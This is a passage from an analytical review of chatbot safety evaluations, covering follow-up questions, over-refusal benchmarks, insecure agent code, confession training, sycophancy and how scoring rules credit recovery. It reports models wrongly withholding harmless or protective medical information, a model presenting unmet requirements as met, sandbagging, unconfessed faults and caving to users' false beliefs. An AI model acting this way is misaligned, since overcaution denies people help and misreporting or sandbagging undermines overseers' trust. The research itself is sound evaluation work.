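Zheng and colleagues tested follow-ups from users who have harmless purposes but whose requests sound dangerous. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 queries, such as how to impersonate a public figure on social media. Each query has a harmless purpose (in this example, a course in social media marketing) and a list of about 18 pieces of information that would serve that purpose. A simulated user then sent one to five more messages. In some conversations at least one message explained the purpose, and in others the user only complained, reworded the request or said something like "I see, okay."

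The figures below are averages over the 14 models, with the range in brackets.

| What the model received | Useful information provided | Harm score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The opening query alone | 24% (10.5% to 37.6%) | 1.7 |
| The query with its purpose stated at once | 53% (25.2% to 72.1%) | 2.1 |
| Follow-ups that explained the purpose | 60% (37.0% to 75.2%) | 3.2 |
| Follow-ups that explained nothing | 35% (15.3% to 49.6%) | 2.4 |

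The models could supply far more useful information than they did at first. Stating the purpose in the opening message more than doubled the average without any follow-up. Explaining it later did slightly better, but partly because useful information counts whichever answer it appears in, and longer conversations have more answers. Follow-ups without an explanation produced less than a third of the improvement.

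The models' ranking changed too. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, provided the least information at first (10.5%) but reached 52.5% once the user had explained, more than either Claude model in the test.

These results are mainly about usefulness. The first answer wrongly withheld harmless information, and the follow-up got the model to provide it. The harm score rose, though it would tend to rise in a longer conversation anyway because only the worst answer counts. It rose by 0.7 points even when the user explained nothing, and by roughly another 0.8 when the user gave an explanation. The average stayed below 4, the level at which Zheng and colleagues call an answer harmful, but conversations that began with a flat refusal ended with about the same harm score as those that began with a helpful answer.

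The users in CarryOnBench are harmless by design, so the harm score may rise without anyone in these conversations getting hurt. But a malicious user could also mention a marketing course. CarryOnBench is good evidence that a first answer can be much less useful than later ones. It contains no dangerous first answers that a follow-up made safe, so it can't show how often that happens.

### When the answer leaves something out

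Withholding information becomes a safety problem when the information would have protected someone. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios and scored harmful omissions (0 to 4) separately from harmful statements (0 to 3). Every model did worse on omissions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for harmful statements. This is partly because Gringras chose situations in which models tend to be too cautious.

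IatroBench presents 22 cases to each model twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's, with no follow-ups. In one case, the patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose in all five runs. When the patient asked, it refused to give a schedule in all five runs, but warned about stopping and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription.

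Gringras checked eight of these cases in detail for five models. Answers to patients included 68.9% of the important steps that safety training might lead a model to withhold, compared with 82.0% in answers to doctors. For other important steps, the two figures were almost equal (71.2% and 72.9%). The models could therefore have told patients more than they did, as in CarryOnBench.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the AI judges disagreed sharply about what counts as an omission. Claude Opus 4.6, the stricter judge, marked down 551 answers for omissions, and the other judge gave 477 of those a clean score. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded its own answers, and it scored those to patients 0.65 points worse than those to doctors. The other judge put that difference at 0.06. Both judges found a gap on average across the models.

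The patient with ten days of alprazolam can at least see that the answer contains no schedule, and can write back to explain why the usual advice won't work. The woman who asked about ibuprofen has no similar sign that she needs to ask again.

Omissions are also the most common type of severe error when the person asking is a doctor. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and specialist medical tools on cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Asking for a complete answer in the opening message improved the general-purpose models but made the specialist tools worse.

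The same team ran an experiment in which 101 doctors had access to a GPT-5.4 chatbot for some of their cases. Doctors used it in 222 cases, sending an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages wasn't associated with better treatment plans. Doctors may have asked more about the harder cases, which would hide a benefit. But the chatbot had often already made good recommendations that the doctor left out of the plan, and another question wouldn't have fixed that.

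### Does mentioning security produce safer code?

Software allows a more objective test, because researchers can attack the finished program. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six recent coding agents 450 tasks based on real security flaws. The requests described what the program should do without mentioning security, as an ordinary user's might. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, depending on the agent, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and passed the security tests. A user who tries a program that works but failed the security tests will see nothing wrong with it.

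Other comparisons suggest that a general reminder about security achieves little, so these figures may not show a large gap between what agents do by default and what they can do when asked. In *Broken by Default* (2026), telling five models to follow good security practice lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. *RealSec-bench* (2026) reports no significant average improvement from security guidelines. In *CodeAssay* (2026), a security-focused prompt made programs longer but didn't consistently reduce the number of problems that automatic scanners found. These tests used older models, and current ones may respond better.

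Specific instructions had more effect. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared plain requests with requests that included a set of security requirements. When a model wrote the code directly, 86% of the working programs resisted attack with the requirements, compared with 65% without them. Yet the number of programs that both worked and resisted attack hardly changed (18 out of 28 with the requirements and 17 without). Those figures imply that about 21 programs worked with the requirements and 26 without them, so the requirements may have broken some programs.

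*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off. Asking agents to identify likely weaknesses first, or telling them which to avoid, made the code more secure but lowered the share of working programs by seven percentage points.

All of these experiments put the reminder in the opening request. A follow-up might work better because the model then has finished code to inspect. Still, the results give little reason to expect that asking "Is this secure?" would fix most of the flaws. If it wouldn't, the agent's code is unsafe whether or not the user asks, and it matters little that users rarely follow up.

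### Will a model report its own faults?

Sometimes a model takes a shortcut and presents the result as if it had done the job. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making the lengths match. When prompted in a further message to report on its own work, it answered that it hadn't met the requirement.

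OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their own faults reliably. After answering, the model receives a separate instruction to list what the answer should have achieved, say whether it did, and note any uncertainties. OpenAI calls this report a confession. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the original answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault.

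OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared confessions before and after training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to list this as a failure, instead of saying it was unsure. The results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score.

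All these results come from the company that trained the model, and they may be weak evidence of how a chatbot responds when an ordinary user asks whether it made something up. The faults the model did not report are also the kind that matters most for the ibuprofen answer. According to OpenAI, almost all of them occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. A model that doesn't identify the missing warning as a fault won't report it. Barak and colleagues make a similar point, that a model might answer their questions honestly "but not ... questions we did not know to ask for."

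### "Are you sure?"

A neutral challenge such as "Are you sure?" gives the model no new facts and no hint about where an error might be. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put this question to four models after they answered each of 200 maths and reasoning questions. They also separately tested the reply "You are wrong!" on the same first answers. The percentages below come from their counts.

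| Model | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% | 1% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 7% | 16% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 54% | 16% | 23% |

Most wrong answers stayed wrong after either message. Some models also abandoned many right answers, so a user who challenges every answer could end up with fewer right ones. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *a* of its right ones, challenging every answer improves accuracy only when more than *a* / (*a* + *c*) of its first answers are wrong. When the challenge is "Are you sure?", that threshold is about 5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.2.

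These models are no longer the newest, and they differ so much that none of the figures can safely be applied to a current chatbot. Models may also respond differently to maths questions than to questions about medicines. But the results show that a user who probes a wrong answer will often get the same mistake again.

Asking models to rate their confidence didn't help much either. Saadat and Nemzer had each model rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added the rating to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got the best average score, 69.0, which they interpret as good calibration. But it got 169 of the 200 questions right, so it would also have scored 69.0 by giving a rating of 100 every time. The score is therefore no evidence that a user could have used its ratings to spot the wrong answers.

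### When the user pushes a mistaken belief

Users can also be wrong. If the woman with the sore back replied that her sister takes twice the dose without trouble, a model that then endorsed the higher dose would replace a correct answer with a dangerous one. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested how long 17 models resisted pressure from the user over five turns. In one part, the model had to defend a position in a debate while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. GPT-4o kept to its position for an average of 4.7 answers out of five. In another, the opening question contained a false belief, which the user then defended with growing confidence and personal anecdotes. GPT-4o resisted for an average of 2.9 answers.

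Anecdotes and confident claims may be harder for models to resist than bare disagreement, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The debate questions had no agreed right answer. In the false-belief part, a model that missed the false belief in its first answer scored zero before the user applied any pressure, so the lower average partly reflects bad first answers. Explicitly telling GPT-4o not to be sycophantic raised its average in that part only from 2.9 to 3.3.

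Within the same model family, larger models and those trained to reason at length generally held out longer. All of these models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that a second message can make a good answer worse.

### Specific questions and new facts

A specific follow-up question should prompt the missing warning more reliably than "Are you sure?" For example, "Is that safe with my other tablets?" raises the subject of interactions, even though it doesn't name warfarin. CarryOnBench offers some indirect support. Zheng and colleagues compared the useful information in each model's answers to different kinds of follow-up with that model's average.

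| Follow-up | Useful information, compared with the model's average |
|---|---|
| Explains the purpose | 16.4 points higher |
| Asks again, making the purpose clear | 14.9 points higher |
| Asks about a related topic | 8.6 points higher |
| Complains, or rewords the request without adding anything | 7.1 points lower |
| Briefly acknowledges the answer | 16.1 points lower |

The last row is unsurprising, since a reply to "I see, okay" has little to add. Among the first four rows, complaining about an unhelpful answer did much worse than explaining what the answer was for. Explaining the purpose raised the harm score by 0.32 points, compared with 0.84 for asking again.

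A follow-up message that adds a new fact can improve the answer in a way that another question can't, because it gives the model information it had no other way to get. If a user writes "I'm on warfarin, by the way", the model can focus on the drug interactions that matter to her. But models often handle facts worse when they come later in the conversation than when they are there from the start.

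Laban and colleagues measured this with their simulated user, which reveals a task a piece at a time. On tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, 15 models did 39% worse on average than with complete instructions. They varied the number of pieces for two of the models, and both did worse with as few as two pieces. When models received all the pieces in one message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main reason for the drop.

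Models tended to make assumptions about missing information, attempt a full answer too early and then rely too heavily on it. Their best results fell by only 16%, but they became much less consistent, with the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubling. The same follow-up question about warfarin might therefore get a clear warning in one run and a partly revised version of the first answer in another.

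This doesn't mean the woman should keep the fact to herself. Laban and colleagues compared giving a model information late with giving it at the start, but if she says nothing, the model never gets the fact at all. Their results suggest that she might get a better answer by starting a new conversation and putting everything in the first message. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at revising an earlier answer.

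### Checks that don't need the user

If users seldom ask follow-up questions, the system could send one automatically before showing an answer. In an early version of this idea, models criticised and then rewrote their own code. According to the summary in *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), Tony and colleagues tried several security prompts on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and this method reduced vulnerabilities the most, but the differences were statistically significant only for GPT-4.

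Review by a different model seems to work better than self-review. On the medical cases in NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had some models revise their own advice and others revise another model's. Advice revised by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than self-revised advice, perhaps because models from different companies make different mistakes. But adding a reviewer didn't always beat using the best model alone. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and a poorly chosen combination could make the advice worse.

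Automatically repeating what the user has said can also recover some of the performance that models lose when facts arrive late. Laban and colleagues found that repeating everything said so far with each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four of their tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions. Restating everything once, at the end, raised the average to 76.6, but in real use, nobody can tell in advance which message will be the last.

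More work by the same agent doesn't necessarily help. In the coding benchmark, Wu and colleagues let agents build, run and test their programs for up to 500 steps, but found that more steps didn't make the code more secure. An agent that keeps checking whether a program works can easily miss a flaw that only an attacker would exploit.

Confessions could be another automatic check, since the system can request one after any answer. OpenAI notes, though, that a confession reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it. To protect the user, the system would have to act on the confession, for example by correcting the answer or showing a warning.

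These experiments show that automatic checks can recover some of the benefit of a second question, but not how much, because none of them compared an automatic check with a real user's follow-up on the same first answers. Checking every answer takes time and computing power, and a reviewer that abandons correct answers as readily as some models did after "Are you sure?" would introduce new mistakes.

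An automatic check could improve the ibuprofen answer by adding a warning about blood thinners, which would be useful to any reader. It couldn't detect that this reader takes warfarin unless the system already had that information or asked her. She would still have to read the warning and recognise that it applied to her.

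## Do evaluations that credit recovery overstate safety?

A model that corrects itself when questioned gets a better safety score only if the scoring rule counts the correction. Most well-known safety tests don't count it, because they score a single answer or judge a conversation by its worst answer. The ibuprofen model would get no credit on these tests for mentioning warfarin the second time. Tests that do credit recovery can make a model look several times safer than it is. They can also make it look more dangerous than it is, if questioning leads it to replace good answers with bad ones.

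### Which tests give credit for recovery?

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a typical test of single answers. In its first version, evaluators sent each model thousands of separate prompts on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm, and automated judges checked each answer for violations. The models never received a second message, so they had no chance to recover from an unsafe answer.

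Some tests use long conversations but score only one answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI built with doctors, gives a model a conversation and asks for the next answer. A judge then compares that answer with criteria the doctors wrote. The tested model didn't write the earlier answers, so it has no mistakes of its own to correct.

Most of OpenAI's safety tests seem to credit recovery. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released in September, its standard tests check whether the final response breaks OpenAI's policies. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes the conversations used in such tests as typically very long and seeded with bad behaviour from past models. A model that answers well at the end has recovered from another model's mistakes. That ability is useful, but testing it tells us little about how the model would have answered the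 opening message.

OpenAI also scores the final message when it tests coding agents for dishonesty, for example by checking whether they falsely report having finished something. This doesn't credit recovery either. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports back, but if the user sends nothing in between, the final message is the first answer the user gets.

Misuse tests often score a model by its worst answer. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks. If the attacks were independent, a model that resists 99% of them would pass a test of 15 attacks only about 86% of the time (0.99^15).

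A strict rule makes sense here because attackers do write back, and a later refusal is no help once someone has copied the instructions.

In CarryOnBench, Zheng and colleagues also base a conversation's harm score on its most harmful answer, so a model can't lower its score by improving later. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B all average 1.5 out of 5 for harm on the opening query, but after conversations in which the user explains a harmless purpose, their averages rise to 2.1, 2.8 and 3.9.

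DistressBench, the test of crisis conversations, counts only the last answer, so a model that recovers by then gets full credit. CarryOnBench's rule for usefulness credits a good point made anywhere in the conversation. Rules like this favour long conversations, because each extra answer is another chance to make a good point.

OpenAI corrects for a similar problem within single answers. Longer answers can satisfy more of HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On the professional version of the benchmark, the deduction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

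The clearest example of partial credit is also in the GPT-6 Astra card. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI runs extended conversations between the model and simulated users, then reports the share of the model's messages that are safe. One unsafe message in ten therefore gives a score of 90%, whether or not a real user would have stayed for the other nine. These tests also appear in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for a related model.

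Other evaluators judge the conversation as a whole. At Nubank, the bank behind the customer-service study *Screen Before You Serve*, a language model gives each conversation a pass or fail on questions such as whether the chatbot mishandled a card replacement. The judging model's instructions determine whether a mistake the chatbot later fixed counts as a fail.

Some whole-conversation judgements are close to a worst-answer rule. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic audits its model Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 on several traits, and Anthropic reports the share rated 6 or higher. For the trait of noticing a test and acting on it, a transcript gets at least a 6 if the judge connects the trait to a concrete choice, so one clear instance would still count if the model behaved normally afterwards.

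Honesty tests that question a model after it has answered can credit it for recovery if people misread them. For example, OpenAI's figure of 4.4% for faults that a model didn't confess fairly measures whether confessions are honest, but it would greatly understate how often the original answers were bad, because it leaves out every fault the model admitted.

Published results don't always show which scoring rule a company used. For example, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated safety results as percentage changes from an earlier model, and readers can't tell from those figures how much credit the model got for repairing a fault.

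The rules are easiest to compare on the same short conversations. In the first below, the model gives an unsafe answer and then two safe ones, as the ibuprofen model might. In the second, the unsafe answer comes last.

| Scoring rule | Unsafe, safe, safe | Safe, safe, unsafe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | Fail | Pass | AILuminate |
| Worst answer | Fail | Fail | CarryOnBench, for harm |
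| Last answer | Pass | Fail | DistressBench |
| Any good answer | Pass | Pass | CarryOnBench, for usefulness |
| Share of safe answers | 67% | 67% | OpenAI's simulated mental-health conversations |
| Whole conversation | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Nubank's customer-service tests |

These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show what percentage of tests give credit for recovery. But the main tests of harmful requests mostly score either a single answer or the worst of several. The complaint about recovery credit applies to a minority of tests, particularly those that simulate a long conversation with someone in distress.

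A model's first answers can get worse while its behaviour in longer conversations stays the same. Anthropic found roughly this when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests. Anthropic reported the two results separately, whereas a combined score could have hidden the decline.

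### How large is the error?

Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, argue that even a fixed test for a search engine is a simple simulation of a user, although its designers rarely spell out which user they have in mind. The scoring rules above also rest on unstated assumptions about the user. Scoring only the first answer suits someone who reads it and leaves, while scoring only the last suits someone who always asks another question and waits until the conversation ends before acting.

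Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and 20% get a harmful first answer. Suppose also that 10% of people probe the answer with a follow-up question, and that probing corrects a harmful answer 90% of the time. Then 200 people get a harmful answer, 20 of them probe it, and 18 get a corrected one. The other 182 are left with a harmful answer. A test that always probes and scores the last answer would report only 20 failures, because probing would correct 180 of the 200 harmful answers.

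In general, the share of people left with a harmful answer is

*h*(1 − *pr*),

while the test reports

*h*(1 − *r*).

The gap depends heavily on how good the model is at repairing its answers.

| Chance of repair (*r*) | Left with a harmful answer | Reported by the test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 2% | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.8% | 18% | 1.1 |

Evaluations that credit recovery overstate safety most for models that recover well, which are also the models that look best on these evaluations. If a model rarely corrects itself, its score is almost accurate.

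The ratio of actual to measured harm is (1 − *pr*) / (1 − *r*), so it doesn't depend on *h*. With *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, the test understates harm about ninefold whether 20% or 0.2% of first answers are harmful. But the absolute gap, *hr*(1 − *p*), shrinks from 16.2 percentage points to about 0.16. A company could therefore understate harm ninefold and still have a fairly safe chatbot.

A test that gives credit for recovery can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A gives harmful first answers 20% of the time and repairs 90% of them when questioned, while model B gives harmful first answers 5% of the time and repairs half of them. A looks slightly safer on the test, with 2% harm compared with 2.5% for B. But if only one in ten users asks a follow-up question, 18.2% of A's users are left with a harmful answer, compared with 4.75% of B's. A buyer who relied on the test would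 choose the model that leaves almost four times as many users with harmful answers.

Scoring only the first answer understates safety, because it ignores users who ask a follow-up question and get a better answer. In the example, it gives 20% instead of 18.2%. Its error is *hpr*, while the error of the test that always probes is *hr*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal when *p* is one half. When *p* is lower, the first-answer score is closer to what users get, whatever the values of *h* and *r*.

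An evaluation that gave half marks for a repaired fault would report a harm of *h*(1 − 0.5*r*), which is right only if half of users probe. Scoring by the share of safe answers is even more generous. If a conversation has *n* answers and only the first is unsafe, it counts as 1/*n* of a failure. With three answers, that weight is right if two-thirds of the people who got the unsafe answer would have questioned it. With ten answers, 90% would have to question it.

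OpenAI's mental-health tests may not overstate safety by much, though. Their simulated users are adversarial, and the worst answers may come late in the conversation rather than in the first reply. People who talk to a chatbot about their mental health may also continue the conversation much longer than people who ask about ibuprofen.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same *r* for the test and for real users, but the test designer may ask more specific questions than users do. Suppose the test's question repairs 90% of harmful answers and users' questions repair only 20%. Then 19.6% of people are left with a harmful answer, while the rate measured by the test is still 2%.

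The formula also takes *h* as given. OpenAI warns that it built its tests from difficult cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, so error rates on them don't represent average use. A failure rate from such a test can't be used as *h* for the public. It can still show how much the score changes under a different rule, provided that hard and ordinary prompts have similar repair rates.

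A judge can also get *h* wrong when it has no information about who is asking. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and finance questions. Another language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, either with no information about the user or with a profile written by someone with professional experience in the field.

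In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit. That is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Without a user profile, the judge rated the safety of answers at about 5 on average. When given profiles of highly vulnerable users, it rated the same answers at about 3, which Kempermann and colleagues label somewhat unsafe. For the least vulnerable users, the ratings were the same as or slightly higher than those without a profile.

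Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the problem clearly applies to the ibuprofen answer, which could easily pass if the judge isn't told about the warfarin. Scoring the first answer removes the error from crediting recovery, but it doesn't help the judge detect a missing warning. Writing more realistic prompts wouldn't be enough either. When the researchers added the details that users said they would disclose, the gap between the two kinds of rating remained.

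Finally, the formula counts everyone left with a harmful answer as harmed, though some of them check with a pharmacist or ignore the advice. It also counts everyone who gets a corrected answer as safe, but some of them act on the first answer before they read the correction.

### When questioning makes the score worse

A test that always probes also gives the model a chance to spoil a safe answer, as when a user claims that her sister takes twice the dose. Let *d* be the chance that probing turns a safe answer into a harmful one. The test then reports

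*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*d*.

If real users question safe answers as often as harmful ones, the share of people left with a harmful answer is

*h*(1 − *pr*) + (1 − *h*)*pd*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

(1 − *p*)[*hr* − (1 − *h*)*d*].

The test therefore overstates safety only if questioning every answer repairs more harmful answers than it creates, which means *hr* is larger than (1 − *h*)*d*.

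Suppose a model's first answer is harmful 5% of the time. When asked a follow-up question, it corrects 60% of its harmful answers, but 5% of its safe answers become harmful. A test that asks a follow-up in each of 1,000 conversations would correct 30 harmful answers and turn 47.5 safe ones harmful on average, giving a final harm rate of 6.75%. If only one in ten users asks a follow-up, about 5.2% end up with a harmful answer, so in this case the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

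The safer a model's first answers are, the more easily this happens, because there are fewer harmful answers to repair and more safe ones to spoil. The table shows the value of *d* at which the two effects cancel when *r* is 0.6.

| Harmful first answers (*h*) | The test overstates safety only if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

Some models abandon far more than 5% of their right answers when challenged, but these figures come mostly from maths and reasoning questions. Abandoning a right maths answer produces an error but no harm, and a model that becomes more cautious when questioned may never turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. To tell whether a particular test overstates or understates safety, evaluators have to measure *d* on safety questions.

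The condition changes if people question harmful answers more often than safe ones. The test then overstates safety only if *hr*(1 − *p*) is larger than (1 − *h*)*d*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probing rate after safe answers. This is harder to satisfy when *p* is higher than *q*, because users already trigger a larger share of the possible repairs than of the possible spoiled answers.

### Why *p* has to come from harmful answers

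An overall probing rate can hide very different values of *p*. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 first answers are harmful and that users question 100 of the 1,000. The overall rate is 10% in each of these cases:

| Whose answers get questioned | *p* | Left with a harmful answer (*r* = 0.9, *d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with safe answers | 0% | 20% |
| Equal shares of both groups | 10% | 18.2% |
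| Only people with harmful answers | 50% | 11% |

The chat-log estimate that users question about one in ten first answers doesn't distinguish between these cases. The student conversations suggest that people write back more often after a failure only when they recognise it.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) offers better evidence. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the chatbot had clearly agreed or disagreed with it. A language model judged whether the chatbot was right, and labelled the user's next message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the chatbot had said. Huang also had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, write a reply to the same conversations.

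| Chatbot's position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrongly disagreed with the user | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Rightly agreed with the user | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Wrongly agreed with the user | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users pushed back somewhat more when the chatbot was wrong, but whether it agreed with them mattered more. Someone who hears her own mistaken belief confirmed has little reason to object. The simulated user behaved more like a fact-checker. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole when seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong, even though it was supposed to hold that view.

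The percentages cover only people who replied. In a smaller sample where Huang counted people who left as not pushing back, 14.0% pushed back after disagreement and 6.7% after agreement. These rates are close to the one-in-ten estimate, although most of the positions were correct.

Huang didn't plan the comparison by correctness, and two models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct. When a different model judged the disagreements, real users pushed back on 13.8% of the correct ones and 26.6% of the incorrect ones, a clearer difference than in the table. Real users may therefore be better at spotting errors than the main figures suggest. They still pushed back on incorrect disagreements much less often than the simulated user, which did so 49.5% of the time by the same labels.

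This matters for anyone who estimates *p* with a simulated user instead of assuming it is 1. With *h* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.9, the simulated rate of 58.1% implies that 9.5% of people would be left with a harmful answer, while the real rate of 12.2% implies 17.8%. The simulated estimate would be closer than the 2% from a test that always probes, but would still miss almost half of the harm.

Telling the simulated user to rely only on what the real user had shown they knew helped a little. Pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3% when the chatbot wrongly agreed, but only from 53.7% to 52.0% when it wrongly disagreed. Other models, including a second OpenAI model and two versions of Claude, had the same tendency, though their pushback also depended on whether the chatbot agreed, much as it does with real users.

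Real complaints would also give a misleading estimate of *p*. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing errors. These conversations help find questions that models get wrong, but the user had noticed something in every one, so a probing rate from this sample would be far too high for an answer with a missing warning. To measure *p*, researchers have to identify harmful answers without relying on the user's reaction before looking at what the user did next.

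### Simulated users talk more

Simulated users also tend to have longer conversations than real users. *Screen Before You Serve* reports that simulated customers at Nubank had a median of six turns with the chatbot, compared with three for real customers.

| | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| At most two turns | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Six turns or more | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| Eight turns or more | 25.2% | 10.6% |
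| At most 50 words from the customer in total | 22.4% | 89.0% |

Extra safe follow-up turns would inflate a score based on the share of safe answers. If only the first answer is bad, 67% of the answers in a three-turn conversation are safe, compared with 83% in a six-turn conversation. The measured error rate halves, although the customer received the same bad answer.

Longer test conversations can be realistic. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people in a mental health crisis. These had more than a million messages, or about ten turns per conversation, several times the average in WildChat. But people in a crisis may well talk for longer, and Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make its simulations more realistic.

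Simulated users of agents may even give up too soon. In the training conversations that Lv and colleagues generated, the simulated user sent an average of 9.3 messages. The real sessions they studied averaged about 20, including single-message sessions, although a few very long sessions probably raise that average.

Quality scores may also lead developers to choose simulators that talk too much. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a judge rated simulated users higher than a reference set of dialogues (0.851 compared with 0.772), partly because the scoring criteria reward coherent follow-ups and sustained progress, while the reference set included many short exchanges. The two scored almost equally on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length. Developers who chose a simulator by its overall score would be selecting against users who read one answer and leave.

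The extra messages don't always move the task forward. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 6.9% of real users' messages contributed nothing to the task, compared with 18.6% to 50.5% for most simulators trained on conversation data. The assistant still answers these messages, and a scoring rule that rewards later answers will count those answers.

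What simulated users disclose may matter more than how long they talk. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one just asks for help with "a return under Sarah". Simulated users in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also disclosed more than real ones, including details of their relationships and plans.

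A simulated version of the woman with the sore back might therefore mention her warfarin in the opening message. The model would warn her at once, and the test would record a safe first answer that the real woman would not have received. A test can overstate safety this way even if it gives no credit for recovery. Simulated users in that study also gave more positive feedback than real ones, so a test that uses them may rarely show how a model responds to a complaint.

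Simulation can still be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, because an error that affects both equally won't change their order. Tests with Nubank's simulated customers correctly identified the best and worst of four versions but swapped the middle two, and four versions are too few to show that the ranking would usually be right. The simulation also made the worst version look worse than it was, with an average failure score of 0.556 compared with 0.437 with real customers, so extra turns don't always make a model look better.

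Researchers also need simulated users because old logs can't show how someone would have responded to a different answer. The blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes one that can at least leave early. While planning a trip with an agent, it rates each of the agent's actions for progress and ends the conversation when its simulated patience runs out.

A rule like this captures people who leave because the chatbot isn't helping. The simulated traveller can tell when the plan is going wrong because it knows its own budget and tastes. But the woman with the sore back leaves because she thinks she has what she needs. A simulator that stops only when it is dissatisfied would keep her in the conversation until the model mentioned warfarin.

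## Does more harm come from single exchanges or from long conversations?

The woman with the sore back is at risk after one exchange, but a conversation can also start safely and become dangerous later. A man who tells a chatbot every day for months that his neighbours are watching him may get a sensible reply at first and full agreement by the end, and a test that scores only first answers would miss that change.

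The main objection to judging a model by its first answer is that the worst harm may happen in a few long conversations. Even if short conversations are far more common, they could do less harm in total, because one suicide matters more than a great many upset stomachs.

### Ordinary health questions

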